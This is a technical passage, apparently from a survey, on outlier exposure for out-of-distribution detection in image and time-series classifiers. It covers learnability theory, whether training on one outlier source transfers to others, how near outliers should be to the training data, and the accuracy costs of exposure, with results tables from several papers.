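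Label uncertainty can be useful even under the usual definition of OOD. Suppose a system passes doubtful inputs to a person, and any label it gives to an OOD input counts as a mistake. The probability that its label is correct is then

p(i|x) · max_y p(y|x, i)

which is the product score that Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend: the probability of being in-distribution times the label confidence. Accepting the inputs with the highest values of this product gives the fewest expected mistakes for any number accepted. The confidence of an ideal exposed classifier is this product plus [1 − p(i|x)]/K, and with 1,000 classes the extra term is at most 0.001. If the training outliers match the OOD inputs in kind and frequency, exposure therefore trains almost exactly the right quantity for this purpose. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* likewise notes that the best score for OOD detection changes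 when the task also includes the classifier's own errors.

Aldomà and colleagues propose a different product, the class posterior times p(x|D), the density of the input given the training data D. This score reflects both the label and how typical the input is. They tested it on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% OOD images by removing the most uncertain images and measuring accuracy on the rest. Epistemic uncertainty did worst, the highest class probability did better, and that probability multiplied by the true density did best. However, they used the true density only as an oracle, and they acknowledge that estimating it for images is very hard.

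Li and colleagues had already objected that even a perfect density can be the wrong score. In their example, in-distribution and OOD values follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. Larger values are more likely to be OOD, so the best score is the value itself, which has an AUROC of 92%. The true in-distribution density is the same at −2 and 2, even though 2 is much more likely to be OOD, and using it as the score reduces the AUROC to 86%. A wrong density model centred far to the left of the data would do better than the correct one, because its density falls steadily as values increase.

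The density alone is not enough because the optimal likelihood ratio also depends on what OOD inputs are like, which an ordinary classifier has no information about. Outlier exposure, a reject class and a binary discriminator all get this information from the outlier source, which brings them closer to the quantity that Li and colleagues want. Li and colleagues still object that the source may not resemble the OOD inputs that the model will receive. In their test, a reject class worked only when the source resembled those inputs.

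## Whether training on one outlier source transfers to others

Outlier exposure is most useful if training on one source of outliers also helps with others. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a house-number classifier trained with photographs as outliers also learned to detect icons and letters. But transfer can also fail completely, as simple geometry shows.

### One direction or all of them

*RODEO* considers a case where all in-distribution data lie very close to the origin. The OOD inputs form a tight cluster at distance r from the origin, in an unknown direction, and the training outliers form another cluster at the same distance. The best classifier for separating the training outliers from the in-distribution data has a flat boundary halfway between them. If the OOD inputs lie in exactly the opposite direction from the training outliers, the classifier labels them all in-distribution.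 The worst-case error on test data that are half OOD is therefore 50%, the same as random guessing.

Suppose the training outliers cover the whole sphere of radius r. The best boundary is a sphere of radius r/2, which catches the OOD inputs wherever they are, so the worst-case error is zero. This is the outlier game in which the adversary's permitted set contains every tight cluster at distance r. Training on a single cluster would prepare the classifier for only one of the adversary's choices.

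The 50% figure depends on the flat boundary. When the clusters are this tight, a small sphere around the in-distribution data would fit the training data almost as well and detect every outlier. The zero error depends on OOD inputs being more than r/2 from the origin and on having training outliers in every direction.

Covering every direction is hard in high dimensions. With a finite number of training clusters, the best classifier accepts an input that is closer to the origin than to any cluster, so it rejects an OOD input at distance r only if a training cluster lies within 60 degrees of it. In a plane, four evenly spaced clusters are enough. In 100 dimensions, a single cluster covers fewer than one in a million randomly chosen directions, so covering them all takes more than a million clusters.

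If a network treated all directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR images alike, no realistic outlier dataset would prepare it for new kinds of outliers. Any transfer between image datasets must therefore come from the features the network uses.

### When detection is learnable at all

Learning theory asks what has to be true of the data for any detector to succeed. Fang, Li and others studied this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended their results. The learner gets samples of in-distribution data only. It also has a list of possible pairs, each made up of an in-distribution and an OOD distribution, but does not know which pair is the true one. If a share π of the test inputs are OOD, its error is

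(1 − π) · P(reject | in-distribution) + π · P(accept | OOD)

Detection is learnable if, for every pair on the list, enough samples bring this error as close as desired to the lowest possible value, with high probability. It is uniformly learnable if the same number of samples works for every pair, and non-uniformly learnable if that number can depend on the pair.

Where in-distribution and OOD data overlap, even a learner that knows both distributions exactly cannot avoid some error. A learner that knows only that they don't overlap can still make errors, because after any finite number of samples, an unfamiliar input could be OOD or an in-distribution input that has not come up yet. A learner that accepts such inputs may accept most OOD data, and one that rejects them may reject most in-distribution data. Garov and Chaudhuri show that every learner has an expected error of at least π(1 −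 π) on some pair of distributions, which is 25% if half of the test inputs are OOD.

The counterexample uses a family of detectors with a VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) of only 1. It disproves a conjecture by Fang and others that a finite VC dimension is enough to make detection learnable whenever perfect detection is possible. The table shows which further assumptions make it learnable.

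| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between in-distribution and OOD data | Yes | If the in-distribution region has a known maximum size |
| A known limit on how abruptly one of the two densities changes | Yes | If the in-distribution region has a known maximum size |
| The in-distribution region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
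| The region is convex and the in-distribution data have a density | Yes | No |

If the minimum gap τ between in-distribution and OOD inputs is known, the learner can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an OOD input, so its only errors are rejections of in-distribution inputs that have no training example within τ.

Such errors can take an enormous number of samples to remove. If we divide the in-distribution region into N cells, each so small that a sample anywhere in it covers the whole cell, then after n samples the expected share of in-distribution inputs in cells without a sample is at most N/(2.72n). With 10 cells along each axis, this bound falls to 1% after about 3,700 samples in two dimensions and about 370 billion in ten.

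*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) also proves several impossibility theorems but finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical scenarios.

Garov and Chaudhuri assume that training provides no information about OOD data, so their theorems do not cover outlier exposure directly. But if a researcher fixes the outlier source in advance and nothing connects it to the OOD data, the learner could have generated the outliers itself, so they add no information and the impossibility results still hold. If the outliers instead come from the same distribution as the OOD test data, the problem becomes ordinary two-class classification, where a finite VC dimension is enough for learning.

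Real outlier sources lie between these extremes. Any guarantee for them needs an assumption that links the source to future OOD data, such as a limit on the Wasserstein distance in DAL's bound. A learner that knows the minimum gap can learn without outliers, although they might reduce the number of in-distribution examples it needs. Where in-distribution and OOD data overlap, some error remains no matter how many outliers the learner trains on.

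### How few outliers can be enough

Experiments on photographs are much more encouraging than these worst cases. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* studies anomaly detection, in which one class of images is normal and every other class is an anomaly. An ordinary two-class classifier learns to separate the normal class from unrelated outlier images. Each of 30 ImageNet classes served in turn as the normal class, with outliers drawn from the rest of ImageNet-22K. The classifier's average AUROC was 97.7%, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier method without outliers, and it needed only about 256 random outliers to beat that method.

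On CIFAR-10, even outliers from a single class worked well. For example, a classifier trained to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting other anomalies. But an average over anomalous classes can hide complete failures on some of them. Here, six of the nine anomalous classes are animals, and the others are airplanes, ships and trucks. A detector that separated automobiles perfectly from animals but did no better than chance on the other vehicles would still have an average AUROC of 83%.

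*Exposing Outlier Exposure* also compares the two-class classifier with a one-class method when each trains with only one outlier. The one-class method trains a network to map normal images close to a central point in its feature space and outliers away from it. An image's anomaly score is its squared distance from that point. For each normal class, an evolutionary algorithm searched for the outlier images that gave the best and worst results.

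On ten ImageNet classes, the best images gave the one-class method an average AUROC of 79.3% and the two-class classifier 75.5%. The worst images gave the classifier an AUROC of 26.3%, far below chance. On CIFAR-10, the one-class method's AUROC ranged from 43.3% to 77.7%, and the classifier's best was 69.9%.

Nobody could expect to reach 79.3% with one image in practice, because the search chose each image by its AUROC on the test data. For the one-class method, the best single image worked about as well as 32 random ones.

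The two methods differ much as the two boundaries in *RODEO* do. The two-class classifier accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary in feature space, and a single outlier does little to determine where that boundary should lie. The one-class method accepts only what falls inside a ball around the central point. Its loss pulls normal images together whatever the outlier is, so any image the network maps outside the ball counts as anomalous.

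The one-class method lost this advantage quickly as outliers were added. The two-class classifier overtook it with 8 random outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet. The advantage lasted longer on small grey images of digits and clothing, where the classifier needed many outliers to compete.

These small numbers may not apply to the classifiers in the rest of the outlier exposure literature. In anomaly detection, the normal data have no class labels and usually form one fairly uniform group. A many-class classifier has much more varied in-distribution data and must tell its classes apart as well as detect OOD inputs. When *Exposing Outlier Exposure* reversed the task and treated every class but one as normal, the detectors needed more outliers to perform well.

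Random photographs also helped little in detecting subtle defects. The MVTec-AD dataset shows manufactured objects, such as screws and bottles, and its anomalies are damaged items. With all of ImageNet-22K as outliers, the one-class method had an AUROC of about 70% and the two-class classifier 66%, while the best specialised method reached about 99%. Changing the number of outliers made little difference.

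Training on outliers can improve a model less when it has already been pretrained. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million captioned images, can detect anomalies without further training by comparing each image with two captions: "a photo of a" followed by the name of the normal class, and "a photo of something". The table shows its average AUROC before and after fine-tuning on normal images and outliers.

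| Dataset | CLIP without further training | CLIP fine-tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 59.0 | 96.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.0 | 94.7 |
| Textures | 90.2 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| ImageNet (30 classes) | 99.88 | 99.90 |

CLIP already performed well on ordinary photographs before fine-tuning. The large gain on MNIST digits is weak evidence of transfer because the outliers came from EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, which closely resemble digits. Fine-tuning also used normal images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the outliers. CLIP's training data may also have included the kinds of object that serve as anomalies in the tests, but *Exposing Outlier Exposure* notes that CLIP's developers saw only a small average drop in performance after removing overlapping data.

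### When transfer fails

Li and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier with ImageNet photographs (the TIN-597 set) as outliers, but it did not improve at detecting MNIST digits. They think the digits were too unlike natural photographs for the training to help.

But photographs did help the house-number classifier detect icons, which are not natural photographs either. This may be because house numbers look unlike almost everything else, so a network can learn what is distinctive about them from a broad set of photographs. CIFAR-10 images are themselves photographs of objects, so separating them from other photographs requires cues about particular objects, which may be useless for detecting white strokes on a black background.

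Li and colleagues found a different kind of failure when they tested a reject class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using images of cups and skyscrapers for the reject class, and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. As in *RODEO*'s example, the training outliers had put the boundary in the wrong place, which left the missed inputs on the in-distribution side. The experiment is an extreme case, though, because outlier exposure normally uses far more than two kinds of outlier.

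In Shah's study of apple leaves, a reject class did much better when trained on more varied outliers, the same 1,600 ImageNet-O images that Shah used for outlier exposure. The table shows the percentage of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of leaves. "Separate outputs" means the network makes an independent yes-or-no prediction for each class, without a softmax.

| Method | Training outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
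|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | No | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Separate outputs | No | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 |
| Separate outputs and a reject class | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Shah regards the reject class as an approximate upper bound because it requires labelled OOD data from the start. But outlier exposure used the same images, and neither method trained on the cars, textures or flowers in the test sets, so the reject class's near-perfect result is evidence of transfer. It also shows that a failure to transfer can come from the training method rather than the outliers. On flowers, outlier exposure did worse than separate outputs trained without outliers.

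Pretraining probably contributed to the success. All of Shah's networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they already had features for many kinds of object. Even with the ordinary leaf classifier, scoring each image by the distance from its features to those of the nearest training images detected flowers with an AUROC of 81%. The reject-class network started from the ImageNet weights, while outlier exposure fine-tuned a finished leaf classifier, which may have lost some of these features.

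### Keeping training and test outliers apart

Measuring transfer properly requires different kinds of outliers in training and testing. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) does this with a benchmark of 158 time-series datasets, including heart recordings, audio and body movements. Each dataset takes a turn as the in-distribution data. Near OOD datasets contain the same type of signal as the in-distribution data, and far OOD datasets contain other types. A model tested on near OOD data can train only on far outliers, and vice versa.

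Lunardi and colleagues' method, HyperTF, scores inputs by how far their features lie from in-distribution features. It can also train on outliers, using a loss that separates their features from the in-distribution ones. Another option, MixOE, blends examples to make the outliers more varied. The table shows the percentage of OOD inputs a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Univariate datasets record one quantity over time, and multivariate datasets record several.

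| Method | Univariate, near | Univariate, far | Multivariate, near | Multivariate, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 72.6 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 69.3 |
| HyperTF without outliers | 12.9 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| HyperTF with outliers | 12.6 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| HyperTF with outliers and MixOE | 12.5 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

An ordinary classifier accepted 67.0% of near-OOD inputs on the univariate datasets and 62.5% on the multivariate ones, so outlier exposure made near-OOD detection worse. The choice of score must explain much of outlier exposure's poor performance. Both methods use the highest class probability as their score, which worked badly on time series even when Lunardi and colleagues applied it to HyperTF. Many of the datasets also have only a few dozen training examples.

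The results for HyperTF are a better test of what the outliers add, and in those results the outliers added little. They helped most with near OOD data in the multivariate datasets. With far OOD data in the same datasets, they made detection worse until MixOE increased their variety. Models tested on far OOD data could train only on near outliers, which were fewer and less varied.

### What separates success from failure

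The number of outlier images explains little of this pattern. Training on a few hundred random photographs was enough to detect most images outside the normal ImageNet class, while training on all of ImageNet-22K helped little in detecting damaged screws. Transfer depends on whether the features that distinguish the training outliers from the in-distribution data also distinguish the new OOD inputs.

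Transfer is more likely when the outliers are varied, because a network cannot separate its own data from many kinds of outlier with a cue that works for only one. Consistent with this, Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved as the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30 and then levelled off. But a varied source still fails if all of its outliers differ from the in-distribution data in some obvious way that the OOD inputs do not. For example, if the in-distribution data are product photographs and the OOD inputs show scratched products, a network can tell every ImageNet-22K photograph from the in-distribution data without learning what a scratch looks like.

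Pretrained features can make up for some gaps in the training outliers, as they probably did for Shah's flowers. To look for the remaining gaps, a researcher can hold out whole kinds of outlier, as Lunardi and colleagues did, instead of random images from the same source. Good results on the held-out kinds are evidence of transfer to similar inputs, but the learnability theorems show that transfer to unrelated inputs can't be guaranteed without further assumptions.

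## How close to the training data the outliers should be

The distance between the outliers and the in-distribution data affects which cues a network learns. A bird classifier can tell photographs of cars from photographs of birds by the background or rough outline alone, but neither cue helps it detect an unfamiliar species of bird. Training on photographs of unfamiliar birds forces it to learn finer differences. But if some of them show a species it is meant to recognize, the uniform target trains it to be less confident in correct answers.

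The boundary of the in-distribution data is partly a choice. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich et al., 2021) gives the example of a leopard shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a class for cats. One user might want the classifier to flag the leopard, and another might want it to answer "cat".

### The effect of distance in a simple model

A theorem in *RODEO* describes the cost of distant outliers. The in-distribution data follow a Gaussian centred on the origin, with variance 1 in every direction. The OOD inputs follow a Gaussian of the same shape centred on a point a, and the training outliers follow one centred on a′. As in *RODEO*'s example with tight clusters, the best classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the in-distribution data and the training outliers. Its two error rates add up to

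[1 − Φ(‖a′‖/2)] + [1 − Φ(‖a‖ cos θ − ‖a′‖/2)]

where θ is the angle between a and a′, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The first bracket is the share of in-distribution inputs rejected, and the second is the share of OOD inputs accepted. The table shows the result when the OOD inputs are at distance 4 and the training outliers lie in the same direction.

| Distance of training outliers | In-distribution rejected | OOD accepted | Sum |
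|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The theorem covers training outliers at least as far away as the OOD inputs, and in that range the error grows with distance. If an attacker can move every input by a distance of 1, the sums at distances 4, 6 and 8 rise to 0.32, 0.52 and 0.84.

The first row falls outside the theorem, but the same formula applies and shows that outliers can also be too near. The sum is lowest when ‖a′‖ = ‖a‖ cos θ, so the ideal distance depends on the OOD inputs. If they lie 60 degrees away from the training outliers, the ideal distance is 2 instead of 4, and using it reduces the sum from 0.52 to 0.32. In this model, uncertainty about the direction of the OOD inputs is a reason to choose outliers somewhat nearer to the training data than the OOD inputs are.

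### Experiments with nearer outliers

*RODEO* also tests the effect of distance on ALOE and ATD, two detectors designed to resist attacks. Both normally use Tiny ImageNet as their outlier source. When it was replaced with house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise, CIFAR-10 models became notably worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images, especially under attack. *RODEO* attributes the decline to distance, but the change of source also reduced variety, from 200 kinds of object to ten digits or plain noise. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also recommends near outliers. Its recommendation follows tests on Tiny ImageNet of CIFAR-100 classifiers trained with house numbers, CIFAR-10 images or generated near outliers.

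*RODEO* makes near outliers by editing in-distribution images. For a class such as "screw", it finds words with related meanings, such as "nail", and drops any that are too similar. It also uses descriptions of damage, such as "a photo of a broken screw". It then adds noise to a real picture of a screw, and a diffusion model removes the noise while CLIP steers the result towards one of the new descriptions. Varying the amount of noise gives outliers at different distances. A final filter discards images that still match the original class name too closely.

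The table shows the AUROC of *RODEO*'s detector with different training outliers. One class at a time serves as the normal data. The second number in each cell is the AUROC after an attacker changes each pixel by at most 8/255 for small images or 2/255 for large ones.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits | Head CT scans | Damaged objects (MVTec-AD) | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
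| Gaussian noise | 64.4 / 15.2 | 60.1 / 11.6 | 59.0 / 0.5 | 41.9 / 0.0 | 54.8 / 7.1 |
| ImageNet | 87.3 / 69.3 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 64.6 / 0.0 | 76.6 / 36.5 |
| ImageNet blended with normal images | 59.4 / 30.8 | 59.6 / 1.7 | 54.4 / 20.6 | 58.5 / 0.5 | 62.6 / 25.3 |
| Edited normal images | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 | 61.5 / 14.9 | 85.1 / 65.6 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary ImageNet photographs worked as well as the edited images. The edited images helped most with digits and medical scans, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Blending ImageNet photographs with normal images also brings the outliers closer to the training data, but it made detection worse on average, so bringing outliers closer is not enough to improve detection.

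Across a larger group of 11 datasets, *RODEO* averaged an AUROC of 63.5% under attack, twice the 31.7% of the best earlier method. Its advantage was less consistent for classifiers with many classes. Its CIFAR-10 model detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 75.6% without an attack and 37.8% with one, compared with 82.0% and 37.1% for ATD.

### Outlier pools that contain in-distribution data

A large pool of real images that resemble the in-distribution data is likely to include some images of in-distribution classes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that about 15% of Tiny ImageNet's test images show CIFAR-10 classes. For example, six of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes are breeds of dog, and dog is a CIFAR-10 class.

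Dogs make up 3% of Tiny ImageNet and 10% of CIFAR-10. If the two sets of dogs look alike, the outlier density at a picture of a dog is 0.3 times the in-distribution density. By the formula for the best class posterior, setting λ = 0.5 then lowers an ideal classifier's confidence on an unmistakable dog from 1 to 1.015/1.15, or 0.88.

A real network can avoid this loss of confidence by learning which dataset each picture came from, but that is the wrong distinction. Yang and colleagues tested for this with a benchmark called SCOOD, which sorts the test images by what they show rather than by source dataset. Tiny ImageNet's dogs therefore count as in-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, MCD, a detector trained on outliers, accepted 68.6% of OOD images under the new sorting, up from 0.01%. Two detectors that need no outliers went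 from accepting less than 2% to more than 50%. Their nearly perfect scores under the old sorting must have come largely from low-level differences between the datasets, because they had separated the dogs in one dataset from the dogs in another.

SCOOD also provides Tiny ImageNet as an unlabelled training pool, which still contains in-distribution images. In each epoch, Yang and colleagues' method, UDG, groups the labelled and unlabelled images by their features. If one labelled class dominates a group, UDG gives that class's label to the group's unlabelled images and adds them to the in-distribution data. It uses all other unlabelled images as outliers.

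Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that this forces a decision about every image, even early in training when the features are poor. Their method, PSA, leaves out the doubtful images. It scores each image by its negative energy, log Σ_k exp(z_k). After 30 epochs of training on labelled data alone, it sets two thresholds from the scores of the labelled images. For CIFAR-10, these are the 90th and 30th percentiles. An unlabelled image that scores above the higher threshold counts as in-distribution and takes the network's predicted class, one that scores below the lower threshold becomes an outlier, and training skips the rest. Another loss pulls images of the same class together in feature space and treats all outliers as one more class. The network then trains a second time, on the final selection.

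The table shows the percentage of OOD images accepted, averaged over six test sets. ET-OOD is a later grouping method that also assigns every image.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, whole pool | 50.5 | 80.1 |
| UDG | 36.2 | 75.5 |
| ET-OOD | 22.8 | 76.9 |
| PSA | 13.1 | 60.4 |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 46.0%, so exposure to the unsorted pool was no help. Without the option to discard images, PSA accepted 20.5%.

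PSA's main advantage seems to be that it adds fewer mislabelled images to the in-distribution data. About 80% of the images it added showed CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 14% for ET-OOD. The outlier sets differed much less, with 92.9% true outliers for PSA and 89.8% for ET-OOD. PSA worked well even though about 7% of its outliers showed in-distribution classes.

Peng and colleagues also varied the lower threshold, which controls how much an outlier may resemble the in-distribution data.

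| Outliers score below this percentile of labelled images | OOD images accepted, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.1 |
| 1 | 34.9 |
| 5 | 19.3 |
| 10 | 13.7 |
| 30 | 13.1 |
| 50 | 14.2 |

When the outliers included only images that scored below every labelled image, detection was no better than with an ordinary classifier. Most of the benefit came from images that the network could have mistaken for in-distribution data. But raising the threshold also adds more outliers, so the experiment does not separate the effect of their distance from the effect of their number.

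### Blended outliers for fine-grained classes

Near outliers should matter most when the known classes are very similar. Zhang and colleagues built four tests of this kind from datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. In each test, the classifier learned 90 to 200 classes, and 12 to 55 other classes from the same dataset served as fine-grained OOD data. Images from the other three datasets served as coarse OOD data. For training outliers, they used web photographs, after removing 491,000 images related to any of the four subjects.

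Ordinary exposure greatly improved detection of the coarse OOD data but slightly worsened detection of the unseen classes. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's features, the training outliers surrounded the coarse OOD data. The unseen classes were spread over a much wider area, often close to the known classes or mixed in with them. Concentrating on the hardest photographs in the pool made detection of unseen aircraft, cars and birds worse than it was with ordinary exposure, perhaps because even the hardest images in a distant pool are too far from the known classes.

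Their method, MixOE, blends an in-distribution image x with an outlier x′, either by averaging their pixels or by pasting part of one onto the other. If a share t of the blend comes from x, whose label is y, the training target is

t · y + (1 − t) · U

where U is the uniform target. With 100 classes, a blend that is 90% bird has a target of 0.901 for the correct species, and a blend that is 10% bird has a target of 0.109. The model therefore learns to lose confidence gradually, and an outlier that is almost in-distribution no longer has a badly wrong target. *RODEO*'s detector instead puts every training outlier in a single outlier class, which may explain why blending worked so poorly there.

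The table shows the percentage of OOD images detected when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images, averaged over three choices of the unseen classes. The MixOE figures are for the pasting version.

| Known classes | Unseen classes: ordinary | Unseen classes: exposure | Unseen classes: MixOE | Coarse: ordinary | Coarse: exposure | Coarse: MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21.4 | 20.1 | 29.5 | 71.2 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
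| Cars | 56.1 | 52.5 | 68.9 | 87.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Butterflies | 32.8 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Birds | 22.4 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 68.7 | 98.0 | 91.9 |

MixOE was the only method tested that improved detection of both kinds of OOD data on all four datasets. But it still missed almost three-quarters of the unseen birds, and on the bird dataset it was worse than ordinary exposure at detecting coarse OOD data.

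Two further experiments help explain the gain. Blending pairs of in-distribution images, without any outliers, also improved detection of unseen classes, but by less, and it rarely helped with coarse OOD data. Combining this blending with ordinary outlier exposure lowered detection of unseen classes to as much as 20 percentage points below that of an ordinary classifier, and lowered accuracy by as much as 10 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute these drops to conflicting targets for images with similar features.

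### Outliers made from in-distribution features

*BootOOD* needs no outside images at all. It combines the features of two images from different in-distribution classes and treats the result as an outlier. The method relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means lie at about the same distance m from a common centre, with equal angles between them. If a share t of a mixture comes from one class mean and the rest from another, its distance from the centre is

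m √(1 − 2t(1 − t) · C/(C − 1))

where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, an even mixture lies at 0.67m and a 90/10 mixture at 0.89m. *BootOOD* trains the network to place such mixtures closer to the centre than real in-distribution features, on the assumption that images of similar but unfamiliar classes will also fall between the known ones. An auxiliary output handles this part of the training, so the classifier itself never has to fit a uniform target.

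On near OOD data for CIFAR-10, *BootOOD* had an AUROC of 92.4% and accepted 31.3% of OOD images. An ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 87.7% and accepted 53.5%. Outlier exposure did best, with 94.1% and 19.7%, but its training outliers again came from the same source as one of the test sets.

*BootOOD* reports a higher AUROC than outlier exposure on the CIFAR-100 near-OOD test, at 83.1%. However, *OpenOOD v1.5* reports 88.3% for outlier exposure on the same test. On ImageNet-200, *BootOOD* reached 84.2%, less than a percentage point above an ordinary classifier and slightly below outlier exposure.

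The explanation based on distance from the centre is also incomplete. The length of an image's feature vector was the best anomaly score on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it had an AUROC of 43.1%, worse than guessing. The published CIFAR-100 result uses the entropy of the class probabilities instead.

### Choosing a distance for the task

Near outliers suit a system that will mostly encounter unseen classes similar to the known ones, such as a new species or a new model of car. In this situation, photographs unlike the training data did not help Zhang and colleagues' classifiers, but blends of such photographs with the in-distribution data did. If the outliers come from a real pool, the researcher also has to exclude images of known classes, or the network may learn to recognise the source of an image instead of its content.

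A system that could receive almost any input needs varied outliers more than near ones. Training on near outliers can leave a model weak at detecting far OOD data. On far OOD data for ImageNet-200, *BootOOD*'s AUROC was 89.3%, slightly below the 90.1% of an ordinary classifier. *BootOOD* also tested outliers made by shuffling the elements of feature vectors, which helped more with far OOD data than with near. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they gave extra weight to hard outliers.

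MixOE covers a range of distances by varying how much of each image goes into the mixture, and DAL's radius ρ limits how far its adversary may move the outliers. Neither method can determine the right range from the training outliers alone. For unseen classes, a researcher can estimate it by holding out some known classes as validation data, much as Zhang and colleagues did for their tests, but there is no equivalent validation set for arbitrary inputs.

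## What exposure costs on in-distribution and shifted data

A network uses the same internal features for outliers and in-distribution data, so training on outliers can also change its predictions on images it should recognise.

### How the cost arises

Write φ(x) for the features that enter the network's last layer, and η for the size of a training step. When the outlier loss updates the last layer's weights on an outlier x′, the logits of any other input x change by

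−ηλ ⟨φ(x′), φ(x)⟩ [f(x′) − U]

The inner product ⟨φ(x′), φ(x)⟩ is large when the two inputs share strong features. Suppose the classifier mistakes a school bus for a truck. The step lowers the truck logit and raises most of the others, both for the bus and for every image that shares its features. In a ResNet, a common image network, these features cannot be negative, so the step does not move any image's logits in the opposite direction.

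Training on labelled photographs of trucks pushes the truck logit back up, but mainly for similar images. A truck in fog may share fewer features with those photographs, so its truck logit may recover less.

Even an ideal classifier would lose confidence on such images. If foggy trucks are so rare in training that outliers are ten times as dense as training images around them, the formula for the best class posterior gives a confidence of only 0.25 in "truck" with ten classes and λ = 0.5. The ideal classifier would still rank "truck" first, but a real network can also lose accuracy, because small errors can change the top class when the probabilities are nearly even.

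### Familiar classes that look different

Li and colleagues measured this cost with two ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with outlier exposure. The outliers were the TIN-597 photographs and λ was 0.5. They trained for 100 epochs and averaged the results over three runs. They then tested accuracy on three datasets that show the same classes under covariate shift:

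- STL-10, without its monkey class, which CIFAR-10 lacks
- CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs
- CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow and noise, to CIFAR-10 test images.

Exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these datasets, and Li and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly. They argue that this is a bad tradeoff for many systems. A medical classifier, for example, should usually classify images from a new hospital rather than just flag them as different.

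Part of the loss may be due to the choice of outliers. The TIN-597 outliers come from ImageNet, as do STL-10's labelled images and much of CINIC-10. If a network learned to recognise the outliers by the low-level appearance of ImageNet photographs, that alone would make it uncertain about STL-10 trucks. This does not explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images all come from CIFAR-10.

Hendrycks and colleagues also used λ = 0.5, which they chose to keep the effect on in-distribution accuracy negligible, so their choice does not conflict with the result on shifted images. They fine-tuned already trained classifiers for only ten epochs and drew their outliers from Tiny Images.

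The two papers seem to disagree about ordinary accuracy, and here later evidence favours Hendrycks and colleagues. *AOE* used almost the same set-up as Li and colleagues, with the same network, outliers and number of epochs. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 77.3 | 86.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.6 | 76.8 | 85.8 |
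| MixOE | 94.6 | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| DOE | 94.3 | 75.7 | 79.9 |
| DAL | 93.0 | 75.6 | 86.2 |
| AOE | 94.8 | 76.9 | 86.5 |

Plain outlier exposure lowered ordinary accuracy by about half a point, and on CIFAR-10 the results varied by about 0.3 points between runs. A researcher who checks only ordinary accuracy could therefore miss most of the performance loss that Li and colleagues found.

The adversarial methods usually lose more accuracy than plain exposure. DAL lost two points on CIFAR-10, and DOE lost more than six on ImageNet-200. This fits the minimax view, in which an unrestricted adversary would cap confidence on all in-distribution data. The adversarial methods also did not always detect OOD data better. On CIFAR-10, DAL accepted 21.4% of far OOD images as in-distribution, compared with 13.1% for plain exposure.

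### The classifier's own mistakes

A classifier's confidence should also help a person find its errors on known classes. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether outlier exposure makes those errors easier to find. They trained three kinds of network on each CIFAR dataset, using the cleaned subset of Tiny Images as outliers and λ = 0.5. They set each network's confidence threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions, then counted how many mistakes were also accepted.

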